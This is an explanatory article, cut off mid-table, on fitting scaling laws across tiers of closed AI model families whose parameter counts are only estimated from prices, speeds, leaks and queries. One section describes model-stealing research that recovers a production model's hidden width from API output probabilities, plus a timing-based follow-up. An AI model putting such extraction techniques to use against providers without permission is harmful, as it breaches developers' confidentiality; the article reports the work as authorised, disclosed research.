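# Testing scaling laws within a model family when the sizes of closed models are only estimated

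## What is a scaling law within a model family, and why do secret sizes matter?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well an AI model performs from its size, the amount of data it was trained on, or the amount of computation used to train it. A language model's size usually means its parameter count, which is how many adjustable numbers (weights) it contains. Training gradually adjusts these weights until the model predicts text well.

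Developers usually release several models under one name and generation, each at a different size level, or tier. Together these models are called a model family. The smaller tiers are faster and cheaper to use. Researchers can give every tier the same test and plot the scores against the parameter counts. The curve through those points is a scaling law within the family, and it shows whether the tested ability grows with size and how quickly.

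The best-known model families are closed, meaning that people can use the models only through the developer's service, and the developer usually does not state how many parameters they have. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but a researcher plotting a closed family has to guess the sizes on the horizontal axis.

### What developers disclose

Claude currently has four tiers. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists their prices per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) as $0.50 for Haiku 5.5, $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $40 for Fable 5.2. It also lists speeds and context lengths, but not parameter counts. Anthropic's product page *Claude Haiku 5.5* hints at the order of sizes by calling Haiku a "small model" that works alongside "larger Claude models". Different names don't always mean different sizes, however. The DeepLearning.AI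 article *Behold Mythos!* explains that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model, except that Fable does not respond on subjects such as security and biology, so plotting them as two sizes would count one model twice.

OpenAI introduced the current naming scheme for its GPT models in June 2026. The number stands for the generation and the words Sol, Terra and Luna for the tier, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI lists prices "across three model sizes", at $30, $15 and $6 per million output tokens, but does not disclose the sizes.

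Google has mostly named its Gemini tiers Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, but a complete family under one version number is hard to find. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of releases, includes all three tiers for version 2.5. Among later releases, it lists a 3.1 Pro and a 3.1 Flash-Lite but no general-purpose 3.1 Flash, and a 3.5 Flash and Flash-Lite but no 3.5 Pro.

Developers used to publish the sizes of their models. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 never had a flagship technical paper and that later models came with product pages and safety documents instead of full research reports. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, and the leading American companies now normally keep the sizes of their flagship models secret.

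They publish other information, but it is of little help for this purpose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the kinds of training data and gives a knowledge cutoff, but its account of training contains no size. European disclosure rules have not filled the gap either. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU market, gives the amount of training text only as a range, "More than 10 trillion tokens", and omits the parameter count.

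Missing model sizes limit what ordinary benchmark papers can conclude. *BatteryPass-12K* (2026), which tests whether models can check the digital passports of batteries for conformance, examines how score varies with size. It calls a rank correlation unwise for one group of models because too many closed models' sizes are missing. Elsewhere it can say only that some closed GPT models "presumably" have far more parameters than an open model that beat them. Other researchers use third-party estimates, but these are imprecise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives its estimates a 90% band of about 3.2-fold, and *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) gives only lower bounds for 21 closed models.

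### Two formulas

The classic scaling laws concern loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so that lower is better. Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 found that loss falls as a power law when models grow. In its simplest form the law is

L = E + A/N^α

where L is the loss and N the parameter count. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however large the model became. A sets how much avoidable loss there is above the floor, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. The best-known version is the Chinchilla law, for which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models in 2022. It has a further term, B/D^β, for the number D of training tokens. If every tier of a family had the same amount of training data, that term would be the same for all of them and would merge into E.

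*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) refits the Chinchilla data and puts α at about 0.35. At that value, making a model ten times as large divides its avoidable loss by 10^0.35, or roughly 2.2, so each tenfold increase removes about 55% of the remaining avoidable loss. The paper also found that even Chinchilla's published parameter counts are ambiguous. They differ by up to 15.2% from the counts a standard formula gives, though the main results hardly change whichever set is used in the fit. Errors in the assumed sizes of closed models can be far larger than that.

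Loss is seldom available for closed models, so most comparisons use benchmark scores, and for these the usual choice is a log-linear law:

score = a + b log₁₀ N

Here b is the slope, the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in size. If b is 20, a model with ten times the parameters scores 20 points higher, and one with twice the parameters scores about 6 points higher, because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* relies on a law of this kind, fitted to 93 open-weight models. In that fit, size accounts for 91% of the variation in factual accuracy. A log-linear law can hold only over a limited range of sizes because scores cannot exceed 100%.

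In both formulas, the effect of a size difference depends on the ratio between the sizes. Ten billion extra parameters double the size of a ten-billion-parameter model but add only 1% to a trillion-parameter one. The slope therefore stays the same if every size estimate in a family is wrong by the same factor, but errors that differ between tiers can distort it.

### Why researchers stay within one family

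Besides size, models differ in the data, design and post-training (the later training that shapes how a model answers) that their developers choose. Two models from the same developer and generation are likely to have more of these in common than two models from rival companies, but outsiders mostly cannot check how much the models in a closed family share.

Mixing generations is risky even with a single developer, because a newer, smaller model can outscore an older, larger one, and somebody who pooled them could conclude that size hurts performance. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card for a family of open-weight models, compares two generations on MMLU Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 67.6%, while the newer Gemma 4 E4B, with 8 billion, scored 69.4%, although part of the difference may be that Gemma 3 ran without a thinking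 step. Closed families show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku surpassed Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of the previous generation, on many benchmarks. In the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Opus 5.5 beats the previous version of the more expensive Fable tier on all but one score.

Staying within a family makes the sample very small, since many closed families offer only three tiers. If size had no effect on scores, three tiers would still come out in rising order one time in six. A straight line has two adjustable constants, so three points leave one degree of freedom for judging the fit, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope extends 12.7 standard errors to either side. The power law has three constants and will pass exactly through any three points whose gains per tenfold increase in size steadily shrink, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it.

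### Total and active parameters

Even a published size can be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model has both a total parameter count and a smaller active count. It contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its weights for every token. Gemini 3 Pro has a mixture-of-experts design, which serves to "decouple total model capacity from computation and serving cost per token", according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The card doesn't give the model's total or active parameter count.

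Google DeepMind publishes both for Gemma 4. The family has four dense models and one mixture-of-experts model, the 26B A4B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts, plus one shared expert, for each token. The two smallest models have large embedding tables used only for quick lookups, and Google leaves these tables out of what it calls the effective count.

| Gemma 4 model | Total parameters | Active or effective parameters | MMLU Pro |
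|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5.1 billion | 2.3 billion | 60.0% |
| E4B | 8 billion | 4.5 billion | 69.4% |
| 12B | 11.95 billion | 11.95 billion | 77.2% |
| 26B A4B | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 82.6% |
| 31B | 30.7 billion | 30.7 billion | 85.2% |

The 26B A4B is the second-largest of the five models by total count but the second-smallest by active count. A least-squares line through the five scores rises by about 30 points per tenfold increase in total parameters, but by only 17 per tenfold increase in the counts in the third column. Some of that drop comes from the lookup tables, since leaving them out for the two small models while keeping the 26B A4B at its full 25.2 billion gives a slope of 21. These differences come entirely from the choice between published numbers. A researcher studying a closed family usually cannot make that choice, because an outside estimate may reflect either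 count or a mixture of the two.

The choice between total and active parameters also affects which model counts as larger. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) studies inverse scaling, where a larger model does worse than a smaller one from its family, in models that handle images and text. One family includes a Qwen model with 30 billion total parameters, 3 billion of them active, and a dense model with 8 billion. The researchers found 375 cases of inverse scaling, and 326 remained when they kept only pairs in which the larger model had at least twice as many total parameters. Applying the same rule to active parameters removes pairs in which the supposedly larger model activates fewer parameters. The researchers concluded that the number of cases depends on whether such a model counts as larger, but their finding that the effect recurs across families does not.

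### Four different claims

"This ability scales with size" can mean at least four things, and papers often slide from one to another.

The weakest scaling claim is that larger models score higher. Testing it requires only a ranking of the models by size. Anthropic comes close to this claim in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports that the model trails the company's Opus and Mythos-class models "in almost all cases". Reading this as a claim about size requires assuming that the higher tiers are also the larger models. Even under that assumption, a larger model can score lower. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) tested models on supply-chain tasks that require long sequences of tool calls. Without written procedures to follow, GPT-5 nano scored 25.5%, GPT-5 mini 46.9% and the full GPT-5 35.7%, so the middle tier scored highest.

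The slope is the gain in score from a tenfold increase in size, so estimating it requires the ratios between the models' sizes. The full GPT-5 scores 10.2 points higher than nano on those tasks. If it is ten times as large, the slope is 10.2 points per tenfold increase, and if it is a hundred times as large, the slope is 5.1. Guan and colleagues also found that written procedures raised nano's score by 59 points, and took such gains as a sign that context can do more than "model scaling alone". That is a fair reading for the three GPT-5 tiers on sale, and it doesn't require parameter counts. Extending it to scaling in general would require the size ratios, which the researchers did not have.

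Claims about shape concern whether the gain per tenfold increase in size shrinks or grows as models get larger. They are more fragile because they depend on the sizes of the middle tiers. When the embedding tables are counted in model size, Gemma 4's MMLU Pro score rises by 47 points per tenfold increase between the E2B and the 12B, and by 20 between the 12B and the 31B, which looks like strongly diminishing returns. Without the tables, the same scores give 24 instead of 47 for the first figure, and the curve is close to a straight line.

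Extrapolation, the riskiest of the four, predicts what a still larger model would score. Any error in the slope or shape of the fitted line carries over to the prediction and grows with the distance to the new model. The straight line through the Gemma 4 scores reaches 100% at about 87 billion parameters if size is measured in total parameters, and at about 220 billion if it is measured in active parameters. Neither line can be right that far out, because the scores must level off before 100%. For a closed family, a forecaster would also have to guess the new model's size.

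## How are sizes estimated from prices, speeds and reports?

A developer can keep a model's parameter count secret, but customers still see how fast the model generates text and what it costs. Both depend partly on size, so outsiders try to estimate size from them. Other size figures come from leaks, rumours and executives' remarks.

### From speed to size

A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips must read the model's weights from memory. The more weights there are, the longer this takes. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, worked out the relationship in detail. For a dense model on a single chip, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives

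time per token = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

where N is the parameter count, p the number of bytes that store each weight, B the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chip can read per second) and C the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. The batch size b is the number of requests the chip handles at once. The first term is the time for reading the weights and the second is the time for the arithmetic. One reading serves the whole batch, so adding users makes each token cheaper without slowing anyone down, until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. On Nvidia's H100 chip that happens at about 300 requests.

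Large models run on several chips, which share the work of reading the parameters but lose time exchanging results. Suppose a closed model runs on eight H100s and writes 100 tokens per second, or one every 10 milliseconds. Each H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so together they read about 26.8 trillion. If the model has 80 layers, the exchanges take about 1.2 milliseconds per token by Erdil's formula. In the remaining 8.8 milliseconds, the chips can read about 240 billion bytes, so at one byte per parameter the model can have at most about 240 billion parameters.

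This is only a ceiling. A much smaller model could run at the same speed if the developer used fewer chips to save money. The ceiling also depends on assumptions that outsiders usually cannot check:

| Change to the example | Highest possible parameter count |
|---|---|
| No change | 240 billion |
| Two bytes per weight | 120 billion |
| Half a byte per weight | 470 billion |
| Sixteen H100s | 430 billion |
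| Eight H200s, a newer chip that reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second | 340 billion |
| A smaller model drafts the text, giving two tokens per reading | 500 billion |
| Half a byte per weight, plus drafting | 1 trillion |

In drafting, also known as speculative decoding, a small model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so a single reading of the large model's weights can yield several tokens. The table assumes two and ignores the small model's own running time. Altogether, the same observed speed is compatible with ceilings on model size that differ more than eightfold. Specialised hardware can widen the range further, and Erdil excluded the provider Groq from a comparison with real services because Groq uses its own chips with a different kind of memory.

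For a mixture-of-experts model, it is also unclear whether speed puts an upper limit on the active or the total parameter count. A single request needs only the active experts, but in a batch, different tokens go to different experts, and the chips must read every expert that at least one token needs. If a model uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, Erdil's formula implies that one request reads 6% of the expert weights, 16 requests read 64% and 64 requests read 98%. Speed therefore limits the active count when batches are tiny, but it limits something close to the total count at the batch sizes that make a busy service affordable.

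A researcher can go from a ceiling to an estimate by comparing the closed model with open-weight models of known size. Erdil found that the shortest achievable time per token grows roughly with the square root of a dense model's parameter count. Starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 400 tokens per second, this rule predicts 135 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model. These predictions matched the speeds of leading providers in 2024. Applied in reverse, the rule gives an estimate of 128 billion parameters for a dense model that writes 100 tokens per second and 57 billion for one that writes 150. Because estimated size falls with the square of speed, software that doubles a model's speed cuts the estimate to a quarter, even though the model's size hasn't changed.

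### Adding price: Epoch AI's estimates

A developer that wants to cover its costs must charge at least what the chips cost to run. At the rental rate Erdil assumes, $2 per hour for each H100, the eight chips in the example cost $16 per hour. A million tokens then cost $0.69 if the chips serve 64 users at 100 tokens per second each, or $5.56 if they serve eight users at that speed. A list price of $10 per million tokens could therefore be 14 times the chip cost or only 1.8 times. Erdil found that competing providers of two Llama 3 models charged less than about twice the cost of chip rental. Closed models face no such direct competition, so their markups could be much larger.

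The best-known estimates made this way are from *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, December 2024), which put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion. OpenAI was then serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. The older GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model of serving costs to calculate how fast and how cheaply scaled-down versions of GPT-4 would run, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He warned that the 200 billion figure "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

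The method is rough, and its starting figure is also uncertain. Erdil took GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that came from rumours rather than from OpenAI. If the true number were half as large, an eighth of it would be about 110 billion.

The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends even more on an assumption about profit. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought that a very optimised setup might serve the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. He estimated 400 billion parameters for Sonnet because he assumed that Anthropic charged a significant markup and because the model stayed fast with long inputs. Without the markup, much the same evidence would fit a model more than four times as large.

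Erdil also gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Nobody can properly score that forecast while developers withhold the sizes. His 2025 paper refined the method, but its table of speed limits still relies on an outside report for GPT-4's architecture. Epoch AI estimates training compute instead of size for some closed models. Its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists the figure for Claude 3 Opus as low-precision and inferred from benchmark scores.

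### Fitting a curve to prices

Another approach uses no engineering calculations and fits a curve to models whose size and price are both known. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti did this in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (2026), using a dataset of about 276 models, some with incomplete data. They fitted a power law between parameter count and input-token price, which explained 46% of the variation. The plain correlation between size and price rose from 0.38 for models from 2024 to 0.80 for those from 2026. The researchers took this to mean that prices increasingly reflect size, but noted that a change in the mix of models could also explain it.

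They then ran the fitted curves in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Estimated parameters | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.23–11.7 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10–530 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5–38 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | 17 trillion | 5–54 trillion |
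| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14–150 trillion |

Premoli and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.2 is more than six times as large as GPT-5.4, even though it costs less, because they fitted each year's data separately and the two models fall in different years. Their estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro, priced at $21, is about 145,000 trillion parameters. They say this figure is likely inaccurate and that the method works only within the range of the data used to fit it.

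Even the less extreme estimates are doubtful because the method magnifies differences in markup. Claude Opus 4.6 costs twice as much as GPT-5.4 and is estimated to be four times as large, so estimated size grows with the square of price in the 2026 fit. In the 2025 fit, it grows roughly with the cube. If a developer doubled its markup, the estimated size of its model would therefore be multiplied by four or about eight, depending on the fit. The uncertainty ranges reflect how widely the models of known size scatter around the curve, so they can't be used to tell whether developers of closed models charge higher markups than sellers of open ones.

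The assumed relation between price and size can affect a comparison within one family just as much. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per output token as Claude Haiku 5.5. If size were proportional to price, Fable would be 80 times as large as Haiku. If size grew with the square of price, Fable would be 6,400 times as large, so if Haiku had 10 billion parameters, Fable would have 64 trillion. A slope fitted against the logarithm of size would be half as steep under the second assumption as under the first.

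Open-weight models allow a direct check on whether price follows size. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied prices and performance across providers in the last quarter of 2025. They found that neither total nor active parameter count determined the listed price, and that models with similar active counts had different prices. Most providers charged close to the developer's official price for popular models, which suggests they followed a reference price rather than setting prices from their own costs.

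Speed, by contrast, varied a lot between providers of the same model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among providers raised average speed by about 90% over the developer's own service. Under the square-root rule, that would imply a 3.6-fold difference in size, although the rule describes dense models and DeepSeek-V3.2 is not dense. Li and colleagues disclose as a potential conflict of interest that several of them work for AI Ping, the service that supplied the data. AI Ping has an interest in showing that providers differ in speed, but less obvious reason to deny a link between price and size.

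A regression like this can use benchmark scores instead of prices. Bowdon (2025), in *How many parameters does GPT-5 have?*, fitted the sizes of 47 models to their scores on eight tests, their family and whether they were reasoning models. His estimate for GPT-5 ran from 57 billion parameters at the lowest reasoning setting to 635 billion at the highest. The setting changes how much the model reasons before it answers, so at least part of this 11-fold spread has nothing to do with size. A worse flaw for a study of scaling is that such estimates are circular. If a researcher assigns larger sizes to higher-scoring models and then plots score against size, the curve will rise whether or not size affects scores.

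### Putting price itself on the axis

Some researchers compare models by price instead of guessing their sizes. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested how well models pick the best of four answers. They sorted the models into full, mini and nano classes and used price as a stand-in for "relative compute cost and model capability".

In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the full model costs 12 times as much per output token as nano. With a single judgement per answer, the full model scored 71.7% and nano about 52%, a gain of 18 points for each tenfold increase in price. When the researchers averaged eight judgements, the full model's score rose to 81.5% and nano's to 71.4%, so the gain per tenfold increase in price fell to about 9 points. The best mini-class setup, which also had a short instruction for each type of question, scored 85.8% and beat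 the best full-class result at about a quarter of the cost.

These results show how much accuracy a customer gets for the money, based on public prices, but not how accuracy depends on parameter count. The gain of 18 points per tenfold increase in price would mean 18 points per tenfold increase in size if size were proportional to price, but only 9 if size grew with the square of price.

Prices can also change without any known change in size. GPT-4o cost $15 per million output tokens in mid-2024, and the version OpenAI released that November cost $10. The price fell by a third, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the parameter count changed.

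### Leaks, remarks and rumours

Many of the sizes in circulation come from reports rather than calculations. One widely repeated claim is that GPT-4o mini has 8 billion parameters. According to *Mini but Mighty*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that the model was about as large as the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and close in size to Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. This information comes from the developer, but it is vague because two of the three models in the comparison have undisclosed sizes and OpenAI did not say whether it meant total or active parameters.

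Bowdon later asked Deep Research, an AI research tool, for the sizes of OpenAI's models. It found a medical preprint that put GPT-4o mini in the same range as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Bowdon traced the claim to an offhand comment that OpenAI's marketing team had reportedly emailed to a journalist, and complained that the tool had presented it "like God's Own Word".

A figure for GPT-3.5 had an even weaker basis. In October 2023, *CodeFusion* (2023), a Microsoft paper about generating computer code, listed ChatGPT at 20 billion parameters in a table of results. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* reported the number as a "leak" and discussed how OpenAI might have compressed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers then withdrew the paper, describing the figure as "inappropriately sourced conjecture". Almost a year later, Alan Thompson,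 an independent analyst who keeps a large public table of AI models, still wrote that the withdrawn paper had "revealed" the size. Thompson (2024) used the figure to argue that parameter count was no longer the main indicator of a model's power.

### MEDEC and how a guess becomes a fact

The most instructive case also involves Microsoft. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEC*, tested whether models could find and correct errors in clinical notes. The December 2024 preprint of *MEDEC* gives approximate sizes for several closed models in its list of the models tested:

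| Model | Parameters listed in MEDEC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8 billion |
| o1-mini | 100 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 billion |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion |
| o1-preview | 300 billion |
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion |

Below the list, the researchers say they took the estimates only from public articles and "cannot vouch for their accuracy". They included the figures only to put the models' performance in context. A footnote cites five web pages as sources, none of them from the developers.

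Despite this warning, the main results table sorts the models by their guessed sizes, into groups of 7–8 billion, roughly 100–300 billion and roughly 1.7 trillion parameters. Gemini 2.0 Flash appears in the middle group even though the list gives no size for it. A reader who goes straight to the results sees the sizes presented as facts, without the warning.

One of the five links leads to the page where Thompson repeated the withdrawn GPT-3.5 figure. There he wrote that the available data on GPT-4o and o1 were "insufficient to draw any substantive conclusions". He then made what he called bold assumptions and reasoned that if GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters, o1 could have 200 billion too. *MEDEC* omits the condition and gives GPT-4o's size as "~200B".

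Readers then treated the estimates as disclosures. In the social media thread *A medical paper from Microsoft lists the previously unknown model sizes*, Kellogg called the list "an incidental information leak" and argued that the writers must have thought the information was public. The screenshot in the thread includes the researchers' warning that these were unconfirmed estimates. The footnote gives a simpler explanation for the numbers than a leak, though Microsoft's close partnership with OpenAI makes a leak tempting to suspect.

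Two sources disagree about whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet is larger than GPT-4o. *MEDEC* puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 175 billion parameters, slightly below its estimate for GPT-4o, while Erdil's article from the same month puts it at 400 billion, twice the article's estimate for GPT-4o.

Erdil and *MEDEC* both put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Erdil scaled down from a rumoured 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, and Thompson's page, one of *MEDEC*'s sources, relies on a similar figure of 1.76 trillion. If the rumour about GPT-4 is wrong, both estimates could be off in the same direction. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* made the number look firmer by attributing it to "new research from EpochAI". The article explained the method but left out the warning that the estimate could be off by a factor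 of two.

In a later account of his methods, Thompson (2026) cites Epoch AI as an outside check on his work. He writes that Erdil also put o1 at about 200 billion parameters, but the sentence he quotes from Erdil is about GPT-4o.

### Figures for recent models

Thompson now combines prices, benchmark scores, chip supply data, comparisons with open-weight models, rumours and private contacts at AI companies. His *Models Table* lists GPT-5.5 at 3 trillion parameters, Claude Opus 4.7 at 5 trillion and Claude Mythos Preview at 10 trillion. He says an estimate of 2 trillion means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. The price regression by Premoli and colleagues puts Claude Opus 4.7 at about 46 trillion, nine times his figure, and estimates obtained by querying models differ from both. Because Thompson uses benchmark scores, his estimates share some of the circularity of Bowdon's regression. Outsiders cannot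 tell how much, since he does not publish everything that goes into an entry.

Thompson's best evidence comes from xAI's Grok models. In July 2025 he estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4 each had about 3 trillion parameters. That November Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said that both were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. This is closer to one match than the two Thompson counts, because he had given Grok 4 the same size as Grok 3 after xAI indicated that it was an upgrade of the same underlying model. One match shows that his approach can work, but not how often it fails. Musk also didn't say how many of the parameters are active.

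Microsoft made a more useful disclosure in June 2026, when it announced two closed models and gave the total and active parameter counts for each (Willison, 2026). MAI-Thinking-1 has 1 trillion total parameters and 35 billion active ones, and MAI-Code-1-Flash has 137 billion and 5 billion. The larger model is about seven times the size of the smaller by either measure. Researchers could test their methods on such models by estimating the sizes from speed and price and comparing their estimates with the published counts.

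## Can a closed model's size be found by querying it?

Some researchers try to infer a closed model's size from its responses to large numbers of queries. Responses come more directly from the model's weights than price and speed do, since those also depend on the provider's hardware and business decisions. One approach recovers the dimensions of the network from output probabilities and response times. Another measures how much text or how many facts the model has memorised, on the theory that a larger model can store more.

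### Width from output probabilities

Before a language model produces a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, or hidden dimension. The final layer converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine each token's probability. Vocabularies are much larger than widths. The first Llama models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

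Someone querying the model can use this difference to find its width. In a model of width 4,096, each of the 32,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers. The sets of scores for the first 4,096 prompts can be independent of one another, but the scores for any further prompt will be a combination of the earlier ones. With more prompts, the number of independent directions in which the scores vary stops rising when it reaches the width.

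*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) estimates the widths of six open-weight models by querying them, and comes within one dimension of the correct width for five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate is 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial services did not provide full sets of scores, but in early 2024 OpenAI's service showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Researchers could reconstruct the remaining scores by combining many responses. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. OpenAI confirmed all three. The researchers also recovered the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but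 asked them not to publish. Finlayson and colleagues, who discovered the same weakness independently, published a measured width of about 4,600 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and suggested that the true value was probably 4,096.

The results for ada and babbage fit an earlier guess about their sizes. In 2021, Leo Gao of the research group EleutherAI compared the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models with the scores that the company's 2020 GPT-3 paper reported for versions of several sizes. He concluded that ada was probably the version with 350 million parameters and babbage the one with 1.3 billion. The GPT-3 paper gives those versions widths of 1,024 and 2,048, the same widths Carlini and colleagues found. This is good evidence for Gao's guesses but does not confirm them, because OpenAI confirmed only the widths. Carlini and colleagues did not test curie or davinci, the two larger models in Gao's comparison.

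Going from width to size requires more information. For a dense model built like Llama 3, the parameter count is approximately

N ≈ 13Ld² + 2Vd

where d is the width, L the number of layers (the depth) and V the size of the vocabulary. Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096, 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the formula correctly gives 8 billion. A model of the same width with 64 layers would have 15 billion. In a mixture-of-experts model, extra experts can multiply the total without changing the width. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had a width of 4,096, it might have had about 7 billion parameters as a dense model, or several times as many as a mixture-of-experts model.

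After Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block this approach or make it more expensive.

### Adding response times

Many services still report the probability of each token the model produces. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NightVision, a method that requires only those probabilities and the response times. It collects a huge number of responses, keeps the tokens that appear under many different prompts, and estimates the width from them much as before.

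The researchers then estimate the depth from response times. When the input is long, the time a model takes to produce its first token grows roughly in proportion to L × d × ℓ², where ℓ is the length of the input. The researchers time inputs of different lengths and compare the results with those of open models whose dimensions they know. This gives an estimate of L × d, which they divide by the width d to get the number of layers L. A formula like the one above then gives the parameter count.

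Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models above 3 billion parameters, the estimated parameter counts were off by about 53% on average when the researchers used the known width. An error of that size would put a 30-billion-parameter model at 14 billion or 46 billion. When they used their own width estimates instead, the average error rose to about 65%. Below 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and size often exceeded 100%, probably because other factors account for most of a small model's response time.

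These results fall far short of measuring a leading closed model. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, and the researchers ran the models themselves, so they knew the hardware. They say that their timing method needs a calibrated serving setup and that they have not tried it on mixture-of-experts services or in varied environments. NightVision also typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, most of them input, which would cost about $1 million at GPT-5.4's price of $2.50 per million input tokens.

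One advantage of NightVision over the methods below is that it never checks whether the model's answers are right, so a more knowledgeable model does not automatically look larger.

### Memorised texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, by Ivica Nikolić, estimates a model's size from how well it has memorized popular texts. Almost every large training dataset includes the Bible, *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*, usually many times. If all models have been trained on these texts about equally often, differences in how well they have memorized them should mostly reflect how much they can store.

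He took 37 famous texts and cut fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, at random positions. Each model had to supply the next word. He also used four obscure texts as a baseline, to separate memory of a famous book from general skill at guessing words. The results form a profile of 444 numbers for each model. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, compresses the profile into the one number z that best distinguishes the models from each other. Nikolić then fitted a curve to 19 dense open models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters:

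N = 41.2 × e^(0.62z)

where N is in billions, so each additional unit of z multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. When he left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. He therefore treats half of the estimate as a lower bound.

Nikolić gets a second bound by testing which of two models is larger. For each text, he measures how much better one model remembered it than the other. If neither model had a real advantage, each would do better on about half the texts. The test calculates how unlikely the observed pattern would be in that case, counting all the fragments from one text as a single piece of evidence because they are not independent. Across all pairs of the 19 dense models, about 90% of the test's findings that one model was larger were correct, and it detected about 90% of the true differences. A closed model's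 second bound is the size of the largest dense model that it significantly beats, and Nikolić reports the higher of the two bounds.

Mixture-of-experts models memorize less text than dense models with the same total parameter count, so the method usually underestimates their size. For 15 of the 16 open mixture-of-experts models Nikolić tested, the bound was between 11% and 60% of the total size he lists. Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro both have about a trillion parameters, but their bounds are 405 billion and 111 billion.

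The sixteenth model, WizardLM-2 8x22B, contradicts Nikolić's claim that every bound held. He lists it at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22, and gives a lower bound of 151 billion. But the model is a version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has only 141 billion parameters because its experts share some weights. The lower bound is therefore about 7% too high. The error is small, but it shows that the bounds are not guaranteed to hold.

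For the closed models, the bounds follow the product tiers:

| Closed model | Lower bound on parameters |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 billion |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 billion |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 405 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 104 billion |

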